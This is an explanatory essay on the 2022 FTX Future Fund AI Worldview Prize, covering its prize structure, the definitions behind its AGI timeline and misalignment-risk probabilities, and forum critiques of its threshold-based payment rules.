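# The debate over how the FTX Future Fund AI Worldview Prize was framed

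## What the prize offered and why

The Future Fund AI Worldview Prize was an essay competition about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that paid for work on humanity's long-term prospects, opened it on 23 September 2022 and offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for writing that improved or changed its views. The fund defined AGI as AI that would transform the economy about as much as cheap AI replacing human labour would. It published probabilities for when AGI would arrive and how likely it was to end in disaster, and the largest prizes depended on how far an essay moved those probabilities. Readers began disputing the design within hours. The fund's team resigned seven weeks after the launch, and the fund never awarded a prize.

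### The fund and its reasons

The Future Fund (2022) introduced itself in February 2022. It was part of the FTX Foundation, a charity funded mainly by Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Nick Beckstead was the fund's chief executive, and the rest of the first team were Leopold Aschenbrenner, Will MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan. They planned to give away at least $100 million in 2022 and thought they could in principle use up to $1 billion. Their main goal for the year, though, was to learn how to give at that scale, through "bold and decisive tests" of different ways of funding.

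*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) describes the fund's first 262 grants and investments, worth about $132 million, and the results of testing two ways of giving money. The fund liked "regranting", in which more than 100 outsiders each received a budget to spend on projects they knew about. It was less enthusiastic about an open call for applications, which drew over 1,700 proposals, led to 69 grants and took up a great deal of staff time. It planned to test prizes next. The competition was therefore an experiment in giving as well as an inquiry into AI, which partly explains the size of the prizes.

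*Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) presents the prize first as an inquiry into the fund's own views on AI. AI was one of the fund's top priorities, but the case for spending on it rested on difficult judgment calls that, in the team's view, other people had not examined closely enough. The team strongly suspected that at least one of three things was true: the whole concern with AI was a "misguided sideshow", it deserved even more of the fund's attention, or it was broadly right but the fund was working on the wrong parts of the problem. They expected the answer to change how they allocated hundreds of millions of dollars.

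The fund had already begun to collect outside opinion. Two weeks before the launch, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) published estimates it had made partly because the FTX Foundation had asked it to forecast three questions about AGI timelines and risk. A commissioned forecast gives a funder numbers from people it already trusts, while an open prize pays for arguments and can also reach people the funder has never heard of.

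The second reason was to test prizes as a way of giving. If the competition turned up knowledge that changed the fund's priorities, Beckstead and colleagues would take that as strong support for prizes. If it turned up nothing, that might count against prizes, "depending how it plays out". They also wanted to see whether $1.5 million would persuade experts to explain what was wrong with speculation about AI. People sometimes told them that such speculation was plainly foolish, and that experts could easily explain the errors but had no reason to bother.

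If the fund had failed to find such experts, the reason would have been unclear. They might have had no good argument, never heard of the contest, or not expected a fair hearing. Yonatan Cale, one of the readers who replied, worried that entrants would attack arguments the fund did not hold and that the fund would then treat the lack of a winner as evidence that it was right.

### The three probabilities

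The announcement centred on a table of three propositions, each with a current probability and the levels that probability would have to reach to earn a large prize. The version below adds the more distant levels that would earn the top prize.

| Proposition | Current probability | $500,000 prize | $1.5 million prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI is developed by 2070, humanity will go extinct or drastically curtail its future potential because it loses control of AGI | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
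| AGI will be developed by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will be developed by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30%, no upper threshold | none |

Each figure in the second column is a credence, a degree of belief in a claim stated as a probability. Beckstead and colleagues explained theirs as fair betting odds, so at odds matching their 20% figure, they would be about equally willing to bet for or against AGI by 2043. They did not present the figures as the output of a well-tested model. The third column gives the prize thresholds. Each lower threshold is about half the current credence, and each upper one is a little more than double it. The 2100 question had no upper threshold, possibly because doubling its 60% credence would exceed 100%.

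The first proposition concerns an existential catastrophe caused by misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that their makers did not intend. Writers in this field use "existential catastrophe" to mean either human extinction or a drastic and permanent loss of what humanity could have achieved, which need not involve any deaths. When a reader asked how existential risk differed from extinction risk, Erich Grunewald gave the example of humanity becoming permanently locked into a totalitarian dictatorship.

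Beckstead and colleagues feared both that humans might lose control of advanced AI and that whoever led in the technology might gain enormous power and misuse it. The table had a row only for loss of control.

The team explained in a footnote that, for definiteness, the credences were Beckstead's own and did not necessarily represent those of the team as a whole or its funders. An entrant therefore had to change Beckstead's credences, while the Future Fund had the power to award the money. The rules did not specify what would happen if an essay persuaded Beckstead but not the other members.

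Beckstead briefly explained where the numbers came from. For the risk figure he relied on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose 2021 report breaks the argument for catastrophe into premises and puts a probability on each. Beckstead found those probabilities reasonable, though he thought the final figure perhaps somewhat low. Another reader, Greg Colbourn, noted that Carlsmith had since raised his estimate of catastrophe by 2070 from about 5% to more than 10%, with a 65% chance of AGI by then. Dividing 10% by 65% gives a little over 15% as the chance of catastrophe if AGI is developed by 2070, which is close to Beckstead's own figure.

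The timeline figures came from a blend of rough models. Beckstead expected computers eventually to do what brains do, and he expected hardware and algorithms to keep improving for some decades and then perhaps slow. He described the result as a roughly trapezoidal curve from 2022 to 2100, about twice as high at the start as at the end, with a long tail beyond. This shape roughly fits the table. If the chance of AGI arriving in a given year falls steadily from 2*a* to *a* over 77 years, the average is 1.5*a*, and *a* must be about 0.52% for the total to reach 60%. Over the first 20 years the average is about 1.87*a*, which adds up to a little over 19%, close to the 20% Beckstead stated.

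The 2043 and 2100 figures were therefore two points on the same curve, so an essay that changed one would normally change the other. Beckstead added that he stood by the curve more than by his reasoning for it.

### Prizes, rules and judges

The fund would pay $500,000 for an analysis that moved any of the three credences to a threshold, and $1.5 million for one that moved either of the first two below 3% or above 75%. It might pay intermediate amounts for intermediate changes. It offered only one prize in each of the largest categories, which would go to the most convincing essay or be split in a tie. Beckstead and colleagues restricted the big prizes to big changes because those would have clearer consequences for their grants and would be easier to recognise.

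When asked how likely a winner was, Beckstead said the team was very unsure. Geoffrey Miller, who was drafting an entry, discussed the odds after FTX collapsed, in a reply to Arel (2022) in *Will AI Worldview Prize Funding Be Replaced?* He wrote that a shift large enough to win $1.5 million had always seemed quite unlikely, and that the smaller prizes were the realistic incentive.

Several of those smaller prizes did not require an entry to change the fund's probabilities. The fund offered $200,000 for a new "canonical reference", an original analysis that would become the standard work on one of the questions. The team considered Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Carlsmith's report to be past examples. The fund offered another $200,000 for a canonical critique of its position. The team conceded in a footnote that the threshold prizes might encourage disagreement, and it pointed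 people who shared its views to the reference prize. The fund also guaranteed prizes of $50,000 for the three analyses that most informed it and $15,000 for the next three to ten. If those sums were per winner, the guaranteed prizes totaled between $195,000 and $300,000, although the fund could award fewer of them if someone won a larger prize.

Entries were due by 23 December, three months after the announcement, and had to be original work published after the launch. Entrants usually submitted their work as a tagged post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, or on one of two related sites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. The fund also added a form for work published elsewhere, probably early on, since readers were asking for such an option the day after the launch and the fund had given itself two weeks to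 change the terms.

One of the more popular objections was to the deadline. Linch, a forum member, thought three months suited people who already had a counterargument in mind or in draft. If the best counterarguments were still confused or did not yet exist, Linch thought, people with jobs would need six months or a year to find them. Peter Wildeford suggested that the fund promise in advance to run the contest again if nobody won the grand prizes. The objection to the deadline seems sound, at least for the threshold prizes, since the works the fund held up as models were mostly long, although Beckstead said a winning piece need not be.

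The fund made all decisions. It would not hear appeals or explain individual decisions, and it did not promise to read every submission. Beckstead and colleagues said a large prize would probably come about when someone published an argument, the argument attracted praise or people the fund trusted pointed it out, and the team engaged with it seriously, probably talked to the author, and then changed its mind. They judged the contest themselves because they wanted to improve their own probabilities, and they said they had no wish for others to treat their verdicts as authoritative.

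Beckstead and colleagues also saw that entrants might distrust this arrangement, since people who had spent tens of millions of dollars in a field might not admit that the spending was a mistake. As a check, the fund planned to have the forecasting company Good Judgment Inc. choose a separate panel of superforecasters, people with a strong measured record of predicting short-term events. The panel would independently review a selection of popular or nominated entries and look for entrants who had been wrongly denied a prize. Beckstead and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had shown superforecasters to be better than others at predicting the distant future, and they described the panel as a "lay jury" of smart, calibrated and impartial people.

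The superforecaster jury had limited powers. If it thought the fund had wrongly withheld a prize of $500,000 or more, the fund would pay the entrant at least $200,000, but only one entrant could receive this for each of the three questions. An essay that convinced the jury but not the fund could therefore earn much less than one that convinced the fund. The jury would also see only entries that had already won votes or nominations, so it offered little protection to a good essay that nobody had noticed.

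### The call for criticism

Less than nine hours after the announcement, early on 24 September UTC, Beckstead posted a comment asking readers for "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a project has already failed and explain why. He asked them to complete a sentence that began from the premise that the fund would receive nothing that changed its mind, and to say what it should have done differently. His own suggestions included bigger prizes, more time, other judges and a fuller explanation of the fund's views. He also wanted to hear from anyone who would compete only if some condition were met, and he promised to fix what he could where the fix was simple and the case for it compelling. Two hours later he asked whether anyone had already published something that should have pushed the fund's credences past the thresholds.

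Much of the criticism in the following sections responds to these requests. The first reply came within eight minutes from a user named Habryka, who could not tell which beliefs led the fund to its estimate of the risk rather than a higher one. Others wanted the fund to pay for small changes of mind, or thought that the strongest arguments against its priorities fell outside the three questions. Beckstead had asked for reasons the contest might fail, so the replies tend to focus on faults, though some of the same people called the prize an excellent idea.

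Nearly all of this debate is in one thread. The tag page for the EA Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* (2022) shows 124 comments under the announcement, and most of the other posts on the page are contest entries. The same is true of LessWrong's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page. In one of the few separate critiques, *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?*, Emrik (2022) feared that a large forecasting prize would draw people away from work on making AI safe. About fifty people wrote in the main thread, some only to ask about the rules, so the criticisms come from a few dozen commenters. Most were already close enough to effective altruism to be reading its forum, and the dismissive experts the fund hoped to attract are largely missing.

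The fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022, six weeks before the deadline, over possible "deception or dishonesty" at FTX. *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) reported the resignations the next day. FTX filed for bankruptcy, and Beckstead added a note to the announcement saying it was very unlikely that anyone would be paid. He directed entrants to a contest that Open Philanthropy (2022), another large funder of work on AI risk, was planning for 2023.

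## What the three questions meant: AGI, catastrophe and probability

An entrant trying to change one of Beckstead's three probabilities had to know what event it described, but the table left much of this unclear. Beckstead settled some cases in comments, the last of them more than five weeks after the launch, and left others unresolved. Guy Raveh, a forum member, reported that people elsewhere online thought putting a number on the risk made no sense because the events were too poorly defined. Raveh accepted that anyone would recognise extinction as doom, but thought a seemingly eternal dictatorship would be harder to classify.

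### What counted as AGI

Beckstead and colleagues defined AGI by comparison with a world of cheap AI labour. In that world, for any person who can do any job, some computer program can do the same job for $25 an hour or less. It need not be the same program each time, and whole companies could run on AI managers and workers. They counted AI as AGI if it powered a comparably profound transformation, "in economic terms or otherwise".

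AI therefore does not have to meet the $25 wage literally, because the wage only gives a scale for comparison. AI that could not replace people at, say, emotional support might still qualify. AI that automates scientific and technological progress, which the writer and funder Holden Karnofsky calls PASTA, would probably qualify too. The team guessed that full automation would transform the economy a great deal, but it let entrants make their own assumptions about the size of the effect. Two entrants could therefore agree about every AI system of the next twenty years and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived, because someone who expects full automation to bring only a modest boom needs to see less change before calling it AGI.

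The team also did not want entrants to rely too heavily on growth statistics, which might become less meaningful if events were strange enough. Human extinction would not show up as rapid growth, for example, so the team said that causing extinction or drastically limiting humanity's future would automatically count as AGI. The misalignment risk question assumes AGI by 2070. Without this clause, an AI that killed everyone before it transformed the economy would not have counted as AGI, and the estimate would have left out some of the fastest catastrophes.

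As written, though, the clause covered too much. On 1 November a reader called finnhambly described a person who wipes out humanity with a virus they could not have made without AI. The AI here is a narrow tool and a human makes the decision, yet the wording implied that AGI had arrived. Beckstead conceded that he had not expressed the point perfectly and said he would not count this case. He would probably count an AI that formed the intention itself and developed and released the virus without human direction, even if it could not yet match the economic output of full automation.

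The correction seems right, but it introduces a different test for cases that end in extinction, which depend on autonomy rather than the economic effect that decides ordinary cases. finnhambly had also asked about a company that transforms the economy with a mixture of human staff and many AI tools that are together less general than an AGI. finnhambly thought this should not count but that the wording suggested it would. Beckstead's reply did not address this case. An entrant who expected such a boom before 2043 could not be sure whether it supported a high or low answer to the 2043 question.

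### What counted as a catastrophe

The risk question covered extinction and a drastic curtailing of humanity's potential, but only if they came about "due to loss of control of AGI". A reader called TruePath showed how an entrant might exploit the words "due to". In TruePath's scenario, AGI arrives by 2070 and seems reliable, so governments give it important work in military intelligence and nuclear weapons systems. A large nuclear war is fairly likely before 2070 anyway, and civilisation could not recover from one because people have already used up most of the easily reached fuels and minerals. AGI would then very probably be part of the chain of events leading to the war, even if the war would have happened without it.

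An entrant could push the probability up this way while teaching the fund almost nothing about AI. TruePath suggested that the fund ask how the chance of extinction given AGI compares with the overall chance of extinction, or at least specify what kind of causation it meant. TruePath warned that any entry they wrote would otherwise include plenty of arguments that technically answered the question but missed its point.

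The words "loss of control" rule out much of this. A general who acts on accurate intelligence from an AGI has not lost control of the AGI. Mixed cases are harder to classify, such as one in which an AGI fires a weapon in error during a crisis that humans started. Beckstead did not reply to TruePath.

David Johnston agreed with TruePath and thought the phrase about curtailing humanity's potential was even worse, because the fund had not given a baseline for measuring a drastic reduction. If AGI left humanity comfortable but confined to Earth forever, that would be no loss compared with life today but an enormous loss compared with settling other star systems. Johnston worried that entrants would choose baselines that seemed sensible but differed from the one the fund had in mind.

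The forecaster Eli Lifland got a partial answer in October by asking about two borderline futures. In one, AGI locks humanity into a future that is great by today's standards but has at most 1% of the value humanity could have achieved. Beckstead said this would count as a catastrophe for the purposes of the question. In the other, AGI is aligned with someone's values, but those values are mistaken, for example in giving no weight to animal suffering, and the future has zero or negative value. Beckstead said this would not count, though it would be "a really big deal".

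So the baseline was humanity's full potential, and a future that most people alive today would welcome could count as a catastrophe. A much worse future could fall outside the question if the AI had done what someone wanted. An entrant who put 5% on extinction or permanent subjugation, and another 15% on a pleasant future that wasted nearly all of humanity's potential, would answer 5% on a narrow reading and 20% on Beckstead's, with the lower prize threshold of 7% between the two. Beckstead gave these rulings in a comment nearly four weeks into a three-month contest, so an entrant already at work could easily have missed them.

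### What each probability took for granted

Zach Stein-Perlman asked whether the two timeline figures assumed that nothing would deliberately slow AI down, such as major regulation, a war over AI, or developers holding back for safety. Beckstead said they were unconditional. An argument that society would stop AGI was therefore as relevant as one that AGI was technically difficult.

Trevor Klee took this route in a contest entry on his blog, arguing that the 20% probability of AGI by 2043 should fall below 2%. He thought an accident comparable to the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, or the military taking over the issue, would probably happen first and prevent it. A commenter who worked at the FTX Foundation asked how sure Klee was. If such an incident is 95% likely, and is 95% likely to prevent AGI by 2043, then 20% falls to just under 2%. The argument requires roughly that much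 confidence at both steps, and Klee accepted this summary.

The risk figure was conditional on AGI by 2070, but not on a fixed level of safety work. Greg Colbourn, taking up a point from Michael Dickens, noted that the fund was therefore influencing the risk it was estimating. A high estimate would lead the fund to spend more on safety, which would lower the risk, while a low one would have the opposite effect. Colbourn thought it would be much easier to argue for a risk above 35% "as things stand". Another reader, Joshua Blake, asked whether "as things stand" meant AGI arriving tomorrow, which did not seem useful to predict. Colbourn replied that he meant little further progress on alignment and governance. Geoffrey Miller suggested writing the current level of effort into the question.

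A funder has reason to want both numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk would be 25% if safety work stayed at its current level and 15% with the work that funders are likely to support. The accurate forecast is then 15%. The fund asked entrants only for that forecast, but it would also need the ten-point difference to judge whether the work is worth paying for.

The table also gave no probability for AGI by 2070, the date assumed in its risk question, so it did not provide an overall probability of catastrophe. The fund did not publish one, but simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate. A straight line from 20% at the start of 2043 to 60% at the start of 2100 gives about 39% at the start of 2070. The sloping curve that Beckstead described, scaled to reach 60% by 2100, gives about 41%. Multiplying either figure by 15% gives an overall risk of about 6% from AGI developed by 2070.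 The catastrophe could come later, since the 2070 date applied only to AGI.

That 6% is close to the 5% in Carlsmith's original report, so an entrant who compared Carlsmith's 5% with Beckstead's 15% would have mistaken a small disagreement for a large one. Timelines could also change the overall risk without changing the 15% answer to the first question. An essay that raised the chance of AGI by 2070 from 40% to 80% would double the overall risk to 12%.

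### Fair betting odds

If the fund's probabilities are fair betting odds, a 15% risk of catastrophe means that $15 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens. Within half an hour of the announcement, Michael St. Jules pointed out that nobody could collect on such a ticket if AGI had killed everyone. A buyer should therefore refuse it at almost any price, however likely extinction seems. Loans that borrowers repay only in some outcomes avoid part of the problem, but AGI might change the value of money so much that the terms would be hard to interpret. St. Jules suggested imagining a bettor who watches from outside this world and affects it only through the payout, or dropping the language of betting. Beckstead replied that the team had roughly this kind of outside observer in mind.

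The reply saves the definition but gives up the discipline of a real bet, where people lose money when they are wrong. An imaginary bet can express how strongly Beckstead believed something, but it cannot show whether he was any good at judging it.

Klee went further, doubting that anyone could give an exact probability of AGI by 2043. He thought the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, set a better example. The IPCC also uses subjective probabilities, but it bases them on a great deal of evidence and on detailed published models. Beckstead agreed that his own figures were less exact and less scientific. He was asking people for something more like "thoughtfully explaining your bets", and he thought Klee's standard was so strict that hardly anyone could hold an opinion.

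Beckstead compared forecasting AGI to valuing a start-up such as Helion Energy, a fusion company that had no revenue. An investor might guess the size of the market, the odds that the technology becomes cheap enough, the odds of regulatory approval and the company's likely share of sales. The investor could not make this reasoning fully reproducible, but would still buy at some valuations and sell at others. Beckstead thought AGI forecasts might at best become as rigorous as a good venture capitalist's long-term bets.

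Klee answered that investors work from rough guesses because they have little time and few people can see the relevant information, whereas the fund had at least $1.5 million and, even on aggressive timelines, about twenty years. He proposed hiring 20 postdoctoral researchers for six months to make the subject more rigorous. They could collect the assumptions people were already making and build a model from them, without having to make predictions themselves. Klee said that people would happily write blog posts about AI timelines for free, and that he would have written his own for nothing or for a far smaller prize, but that people would probably need to be paid for the dull work of specifying assumptions.

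Beckstead did not believe that 20 postdocs could bring the subject close to the IPCC's standard in six months, and said the fund would certainly have organised the project if he had. He also thought that analysts with a full year and all of Helion's private information would still fall far short of that standard. He is probably right, but his objection does not defeat Klee's more modest proposal. Two people can use a shared model to find which assumption divides them, even when nobody should trust its final number. The start-up comparison also has a weakness that neither of them raised. Investors eventually learn whether a company succeeded and can improve over many investments, but nobody can build a record of forecasting human extinction.

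In 2024, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* developed that last point into a general case against using such estimates in government. It did not object to private decision makers using them, so its argument doesn't rule out a fund using them to choose its own grants. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, makes a milder case. He accepts that expert judgment may be the best evidence available, but recommends that analysts also express uncertainty in ways other than probabilities. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a single extinction probability can be informative when its time horizon, assumptions, evidence and endpoint are clear. The Future Fund gave dates from the start, but it was still clarifying the endpoint in late October.

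*Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities*, an essay on LessWrong, raises a more fundamental objection. It argues that astronomers could estimate the danger from an approaching meteor even if no meteor had ever hit their planet, because they would agree on the physics, but that people who disagree about AI often disagree about the mechanism itself. If two theories predict everything seen so far equally well, the evidence cannot favour either, and each person's final probability depends on their initial one. One critic replied that people with rival views of AI do make different claims about algorithms, economics and politics, which can be checked now. If so, essays could reasonably change a funder's probabilities, as the prize assumed.

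### One number or a spread of numbers

Alex Bates, a health economist who posted as Froolow, built something close to the explicit model that Klee wanted. His contest entry, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, adapted Carlsmith's argument into six steps that must all happen for AGI to cause a catastrophe. He asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each step. The average estimate for one step, that AI would gain enough power to disempower humanity permanently, was 57%. Multiplying the six averages gave 18.7%. When Bates asked for the probability of catastrophe directly, the average was 23.2%.

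Bates thought these averages hid the disagreement among respondents. He had a computer pick one respondent's answer to each step at random, multiply the six answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. Just over half the results were below 3%, while about one in 20 was 50% or higher. A single low answer keeps the product low because later steps cannot raise it. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% leaves the product unchanged.

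He summarised the 5,000 results with a geometric mean of odds. This method converts each probability into odds by dividing it by the chance that the event does not happen, multiplies the odds together, takes the 5,000th root, and converts that back into a probability. It gave 1.6%, whereas the arithmetic mean of the same results was 9.65%.

Both figures are conditional on someone inventing AGI, so the right comparison is with Beckstead's 15%, not the overall risk of about 6%. The match is imperfect because Bates did not tell respondents to assume AGI by 2070, and ten of them expected it in 2070 or later. He found no significant difference between their answers and the others'. If Beckstead had adopted 1.6%, the essay would have met the 3% threshold for a $1.5 million prize, but 9.65% would not have met the 7% threshold for $500,000.

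A reader named Ross, who worked at the FTX Foundation and was writing in a personal capacity, argued that the arithmetic mean was the right one for betting. Suppose the chance of winning a bet is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. A win pays $80 and a loss costs $20. The overall chance of winning is 25%, so the bet gains $5 on average and is worth taking. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%. (Ross wrote 9.85%, which is the odds before converting them back to a probability.) Anyone who relied on the 9% figure would expect to lose about $11 and refuse a good bet.

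Ross's argument seems decisive for the question the prize asked, since the fund had defined its probabilities as betting odds. The geometric mean is easier to justify for combining forecasts from different people, and other commenters cited evidence that it performs well there. But Bates described his results as possible worlds that humanity might be living in, and the overall chance of catastrophe across possible worlds is the arithmetic mean of the chances in each.

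Another commenter objected to the random mixing of answers. If Aida gives every step 10% and Bjorn gives every step 99%, Aida's overall risk is one in a million, Bjorn's is about 94%, and the average is 47%. The geometric mean of odds of those two figures is only about 0.4%, and mixing the answers step by step first lowers it to about 0.1%, because nearly every combination includes some of Aida's low numbers. Bates called this the strongest argument against his method as applied to AI risk, although he thought the correlations in his survey were too small to overturn his conclusion. He then recalculated the results, keeping each person's answers together.

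| How the survey answers are combined | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed at random between respondents | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Kept together for each respondent | about 17.3% | about 2.3% |

With the answers kept together, the arithmetic mean is slightly above Beckstead's 15%, so on the reading that best fits betting odds, the survey gave him little reason to change his mind. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, makes a related point about a different model, in which humanity has several layers of protection against disaster. He argues that for someone with no reason to favour one outcome over another, dependence between the layers makes disaster more likely than it first appears.

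Bates did not want to defend the 1.6% very hard, because he only weakly preferred the geometric mean and thought the spread of results mattered more than either average. He compared it to buying a house in an area where one bad electrician had wired some of the homes. The homes the electrician wired have a 50% chance of fire each year and the others 1%, so the average might be 10% even though no house has that risk. A sensible owner would find out who did the wiring before paying for expensive insurance. Similarly, Bates wanted funders to spend more on learning whether the risk from AI is high or low, and to prepare a different strategy for each case.

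Ross agreed that distributions matter, and said that the fund's own cost-benefit estimates already used them more than its public statements suggested. But he pointed out that a 10% risk can mean an even chance that the true risk is 1% or 19%, or a one-in-ten chance that disaster is nearly certain. Which description helps a funder depends on what the funder can change. Once an electrician has wired a house, the owner can only discover a danger and respond to it, but a funder might still influence how people build AI. Bates's respondents may have disagreed about fixed facts or about choices that people had yet to make, and he did not ask them which.

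## Whether the payment rule favoured disagreement

Beckstead and colleagues conceded in a footnote that the threshold prizes might encourage disagreement, but they thought the problem "hard to avoid". They wanted information that would change their decisions, and their decisions would not change unless their beliefs did.

Readers objected to the rule for three different reasons. Some thought the fund was paying for disagreement itself. Others thought it was paying for one-sided essays, whichever side they took. Several pointed out that some of the most useful ways to disagree with the fund could not win a large prize.

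### Paying people to disagree

Pablo, a forum member, rejected the last step in the footnote, arguing that an essay that leaves a credence at 15% can still change a funder's decisions if it makes the credence more stable. A fund that expects to keep its present view has less reason to run contests like this one or to save money for later, so it might give away more now. Suppose one funder at 15% expects to be at either 5% or 25% in a year, while another expects to stay near 15%. Both would accept the same bets today, but the first should probably wait before making large grants. Pablo wanted the fund to reward essays that made its estimates much more stable, as well as essays that changed them.

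Beckstead called the idea of a resilience prize reasonable and gave two reasons for not having offered one. It would have made the contest harder to explain. He also thought the best way to make the team's views more robust was to see the strongest arguments for quite different views, which the contest already invited. A belief that survives strong criticism does deserve more confidence, but a critic whose unsuccessful argument helps make the belief stable has missed the threshold and can hope only for one of the smaller prizes.

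Charlie Dougherty suggested a prize for essays that confirmed the fund's views with better arguments than it already had. Dougherty thought the existing rule pushed people to argue for a change instead of working out what was true, and compared it to academic journals' preference for new claims over confirmations. The canonical reference prize only partly addressed this, since it paid $200,000 and someone who disagreed strongly enough could win $1.5 million.

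Jay Bailey worried that the money would affect what entrants believed as well as what they wrote. Bailey expected to be tempted to argue for a probability outside the thresholds and then slant the research towards it. Bailey suggested that entrants settle on their own probabilities before seeing the fund's, and posted the three questions without the figures so that others could do this. The suggestion was sensible, but it couldn't help anyone who had already read the announcement above it.

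Yonatan Cale, who thought humanity was "almost certainly doomed", made the reverse offer: up to $100 to anyone who could lower Cale's estimate of misalignment risk to 35% or less, or of the chance of AGI by 2100 to 60% or less. Because Cale was deciding whether to work on AI safety, coming to agree with the fund would have been the surprising and useful result. Both Cale and the fund were paying people to disagree with them, as anyone does who pays to have their mind changed.

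Some theory supports paying for movement in beliefs. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) sets out the result that, when people update rationally, the expected movement in a belief, measured by squared changes, equals the expected fall in uncertainty. On average, then, a rational funder whose credence moves a lot has learned a lot. The result does not help with a funder who is moved by a persuasive but empty essay, a counterpart to Bailey's worry.

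### Why thresholds reward one-sided essays

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, wanted the fund to pay a fixed amount for each bit of evidence by which an essay moved the fund's probabilities. One bit doubles or halves the odds of a claim. From a probability of 15%, or odds of 15 to 85, one bit would move the fund to about 26% or about 8%.

Measuring changes in credence in bits avoids some absurdities of measuring them in percentage points. Nathan Young proposed that the fund meet anyone who won more than $5,000, give them an hour to move its credences by the same amount again, and pay them the same sum again if they succeeded. If a winning essay had moved a credence from 90% to 99%, another nine percentage points would take it to 108%. The essay would have multiplied the odds by 11, from 9 to 1 to 99 to 1, and an equal shift in bits would multiply them by 11 again, giving a credence of about 99.9%.

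Sempere's main complaint was that thresholds make the payment depend on factors unrelated to the quality of the information. Suppose one essay lowers the fund's estimate of misalignment risk from 15% to 10%, and another lowers it from 10% to 7%. Neither would cross the threshold alone, so either nobody wins or the second author takes the whole $500,000. The fund had partly addressed this case by allowing partial credit for entries that together triggered a prize, but it gave this credit at its discretion and only if the combined change reached a threshold.

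Essays that cancel each other out are harder to handle because the payout can depend on the order in which they are read. A sceptical essay might be strong enough to lower Beckstead's credence from 15% to 7%, and an alarming essay might be equally strong in the other direction. If he reads the sceptical essay first, he reaches 7%, and the fund may owe $500,000 before the other essay brings him back to 15%. If he reads the alarming essay first, he rises to about 29%, short of the 35% threshold, then returns to 15%, and nobody is paid. The rules did not specify whether a credence had to stay past a threshold. The fund could have removed the effect of order by judging everything at the end, but then neither essay would have earned a threshold prize, even though both provided useful information.

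The same rule gives a writer a reason to hide evidence. Suppose a writer has two bits of evidence that the risk is lower than 15% and one bit that it is higher. Publishing all of it would lower the credence to about 8%, which misses the threshold. Leaving out the evidence for higher risk would lower it to about 4% and win $500,000.

Paying per bit fixes this only if the funder pays for each change separately. If the funder paid for the net change, the honest writer would still earn one bit's worth and the selective writer two. Sempere linked to Katja Grace's 2014 post *how to buy a truth from a liar*, about a seller who can show genuine evidence but may withhold some. Grace's buyer pays every time they change their mind within a set period. A seller who stops while the buyer still believes the wrong answer gives up one more payment, so a seller who wants the money will leave the buyer with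 the right answer.

Under a pure version of the scheme, a writer could publish a strong argument, later refute it, and collect a prize each time, so an essay contest would need some protection against this. The Future Fund had reserved the right to give a person only the largest prize their research earned, which would have prevented the double payment. Grace also noticed that a buyer might change their mind in private and refuse to admit it, and suggested tying the stated belief to a commitment to act. The fund did not promise to make particular grants if its credences reached particular levels.

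One-sided essays matter less if a contest attracts advocates for both sides. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, argued that when a decision maker can only reward people according to the decision, it is hard to motivate one person to look for both the pros and the cons, so it can be better to have separate advocates. The prize resembled such a system on two of its questions, which had thresholds in both directions. The two most upvoted essays on LessWrong's page of entries argue in opposite directions: Grace's counterarguments to the basic case for AI risk, and porby's essay on why strong general AI is coming soon. The 2100 question had only a lower threshold, so nobody could win $500,000 by showing that AGI by then was nearly certain.

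### What a small change of mind is worth

Sempere also thought thresholds made entering too much of a gamble. A 10% chance of $500,000 is worth much less to most people than a sure $50,000, so more people might enter if moving the fund's estimate a tenth of the way to a threshold earned a tenth of the prize.

Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that an update a tenth of the way to a threshold is worth only about a hundredth as much to the funder as one that reaches it. On that view the fair price is $5,000. When another reader asked why, Cotton-Barratt gave an example. A fund thinks AGI is equally likely to come soon or late, and divides its budget evenly between grants that help in each case. It then moves to 51% for "soon" and shifts 1% of its budget, and the shifted money does about 1% more good than before. If it moves to 60% instead, it shifts about 10% of its budget, and that money does about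 10% more good. This update is ten times as large as the first and produces about a hundred times the gain.

Lukas Finnveden pointed out that the example needs logarithmically diminishing returns, meaning that each doubling of the money in an area adds the same amount of good. Cotton-Barratt had meant to state this assumption. Both thought the value of small updates would also grow roughly with the square of their size under broader conditions. Economists have studied the value of small amounts of information for decades. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) gives conditions under which the first small amount has no marginal value. But *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) shows that the answer depends on how one measures the amount, and that under the measure it treats as natural, even the first small amount has positive marginal value.

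Sempere's proposal can naturally be read as using bits to measure how far an essay moves the odds. Information theorists also use bits to measure relative entropy, which, for small shifts, grows with the square of the shift. If returns are logarithmic, relative entropy is exactly proportional to what the fund in Cotton-Barratt's example gains by reallocating its budget. A funder could therefore pay per bit of relative entropy, in which case small contributions would earn something, but very little.

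Sempere accepted that large shifts might be far more valuable, but distinguished what a funder values from what it should reward. Sempere thought paying for information was less open to distortion than paying for changed minds. Finnveden added that if a funder puts a probability at 50% and an outsider is confident that the right figure is 60%, the outsider will value the funder's first step towards 60% perhaps ten times as much as the funder does. An outsider who cares about the funder's grants therefore has more reason to want small updates rewarded.

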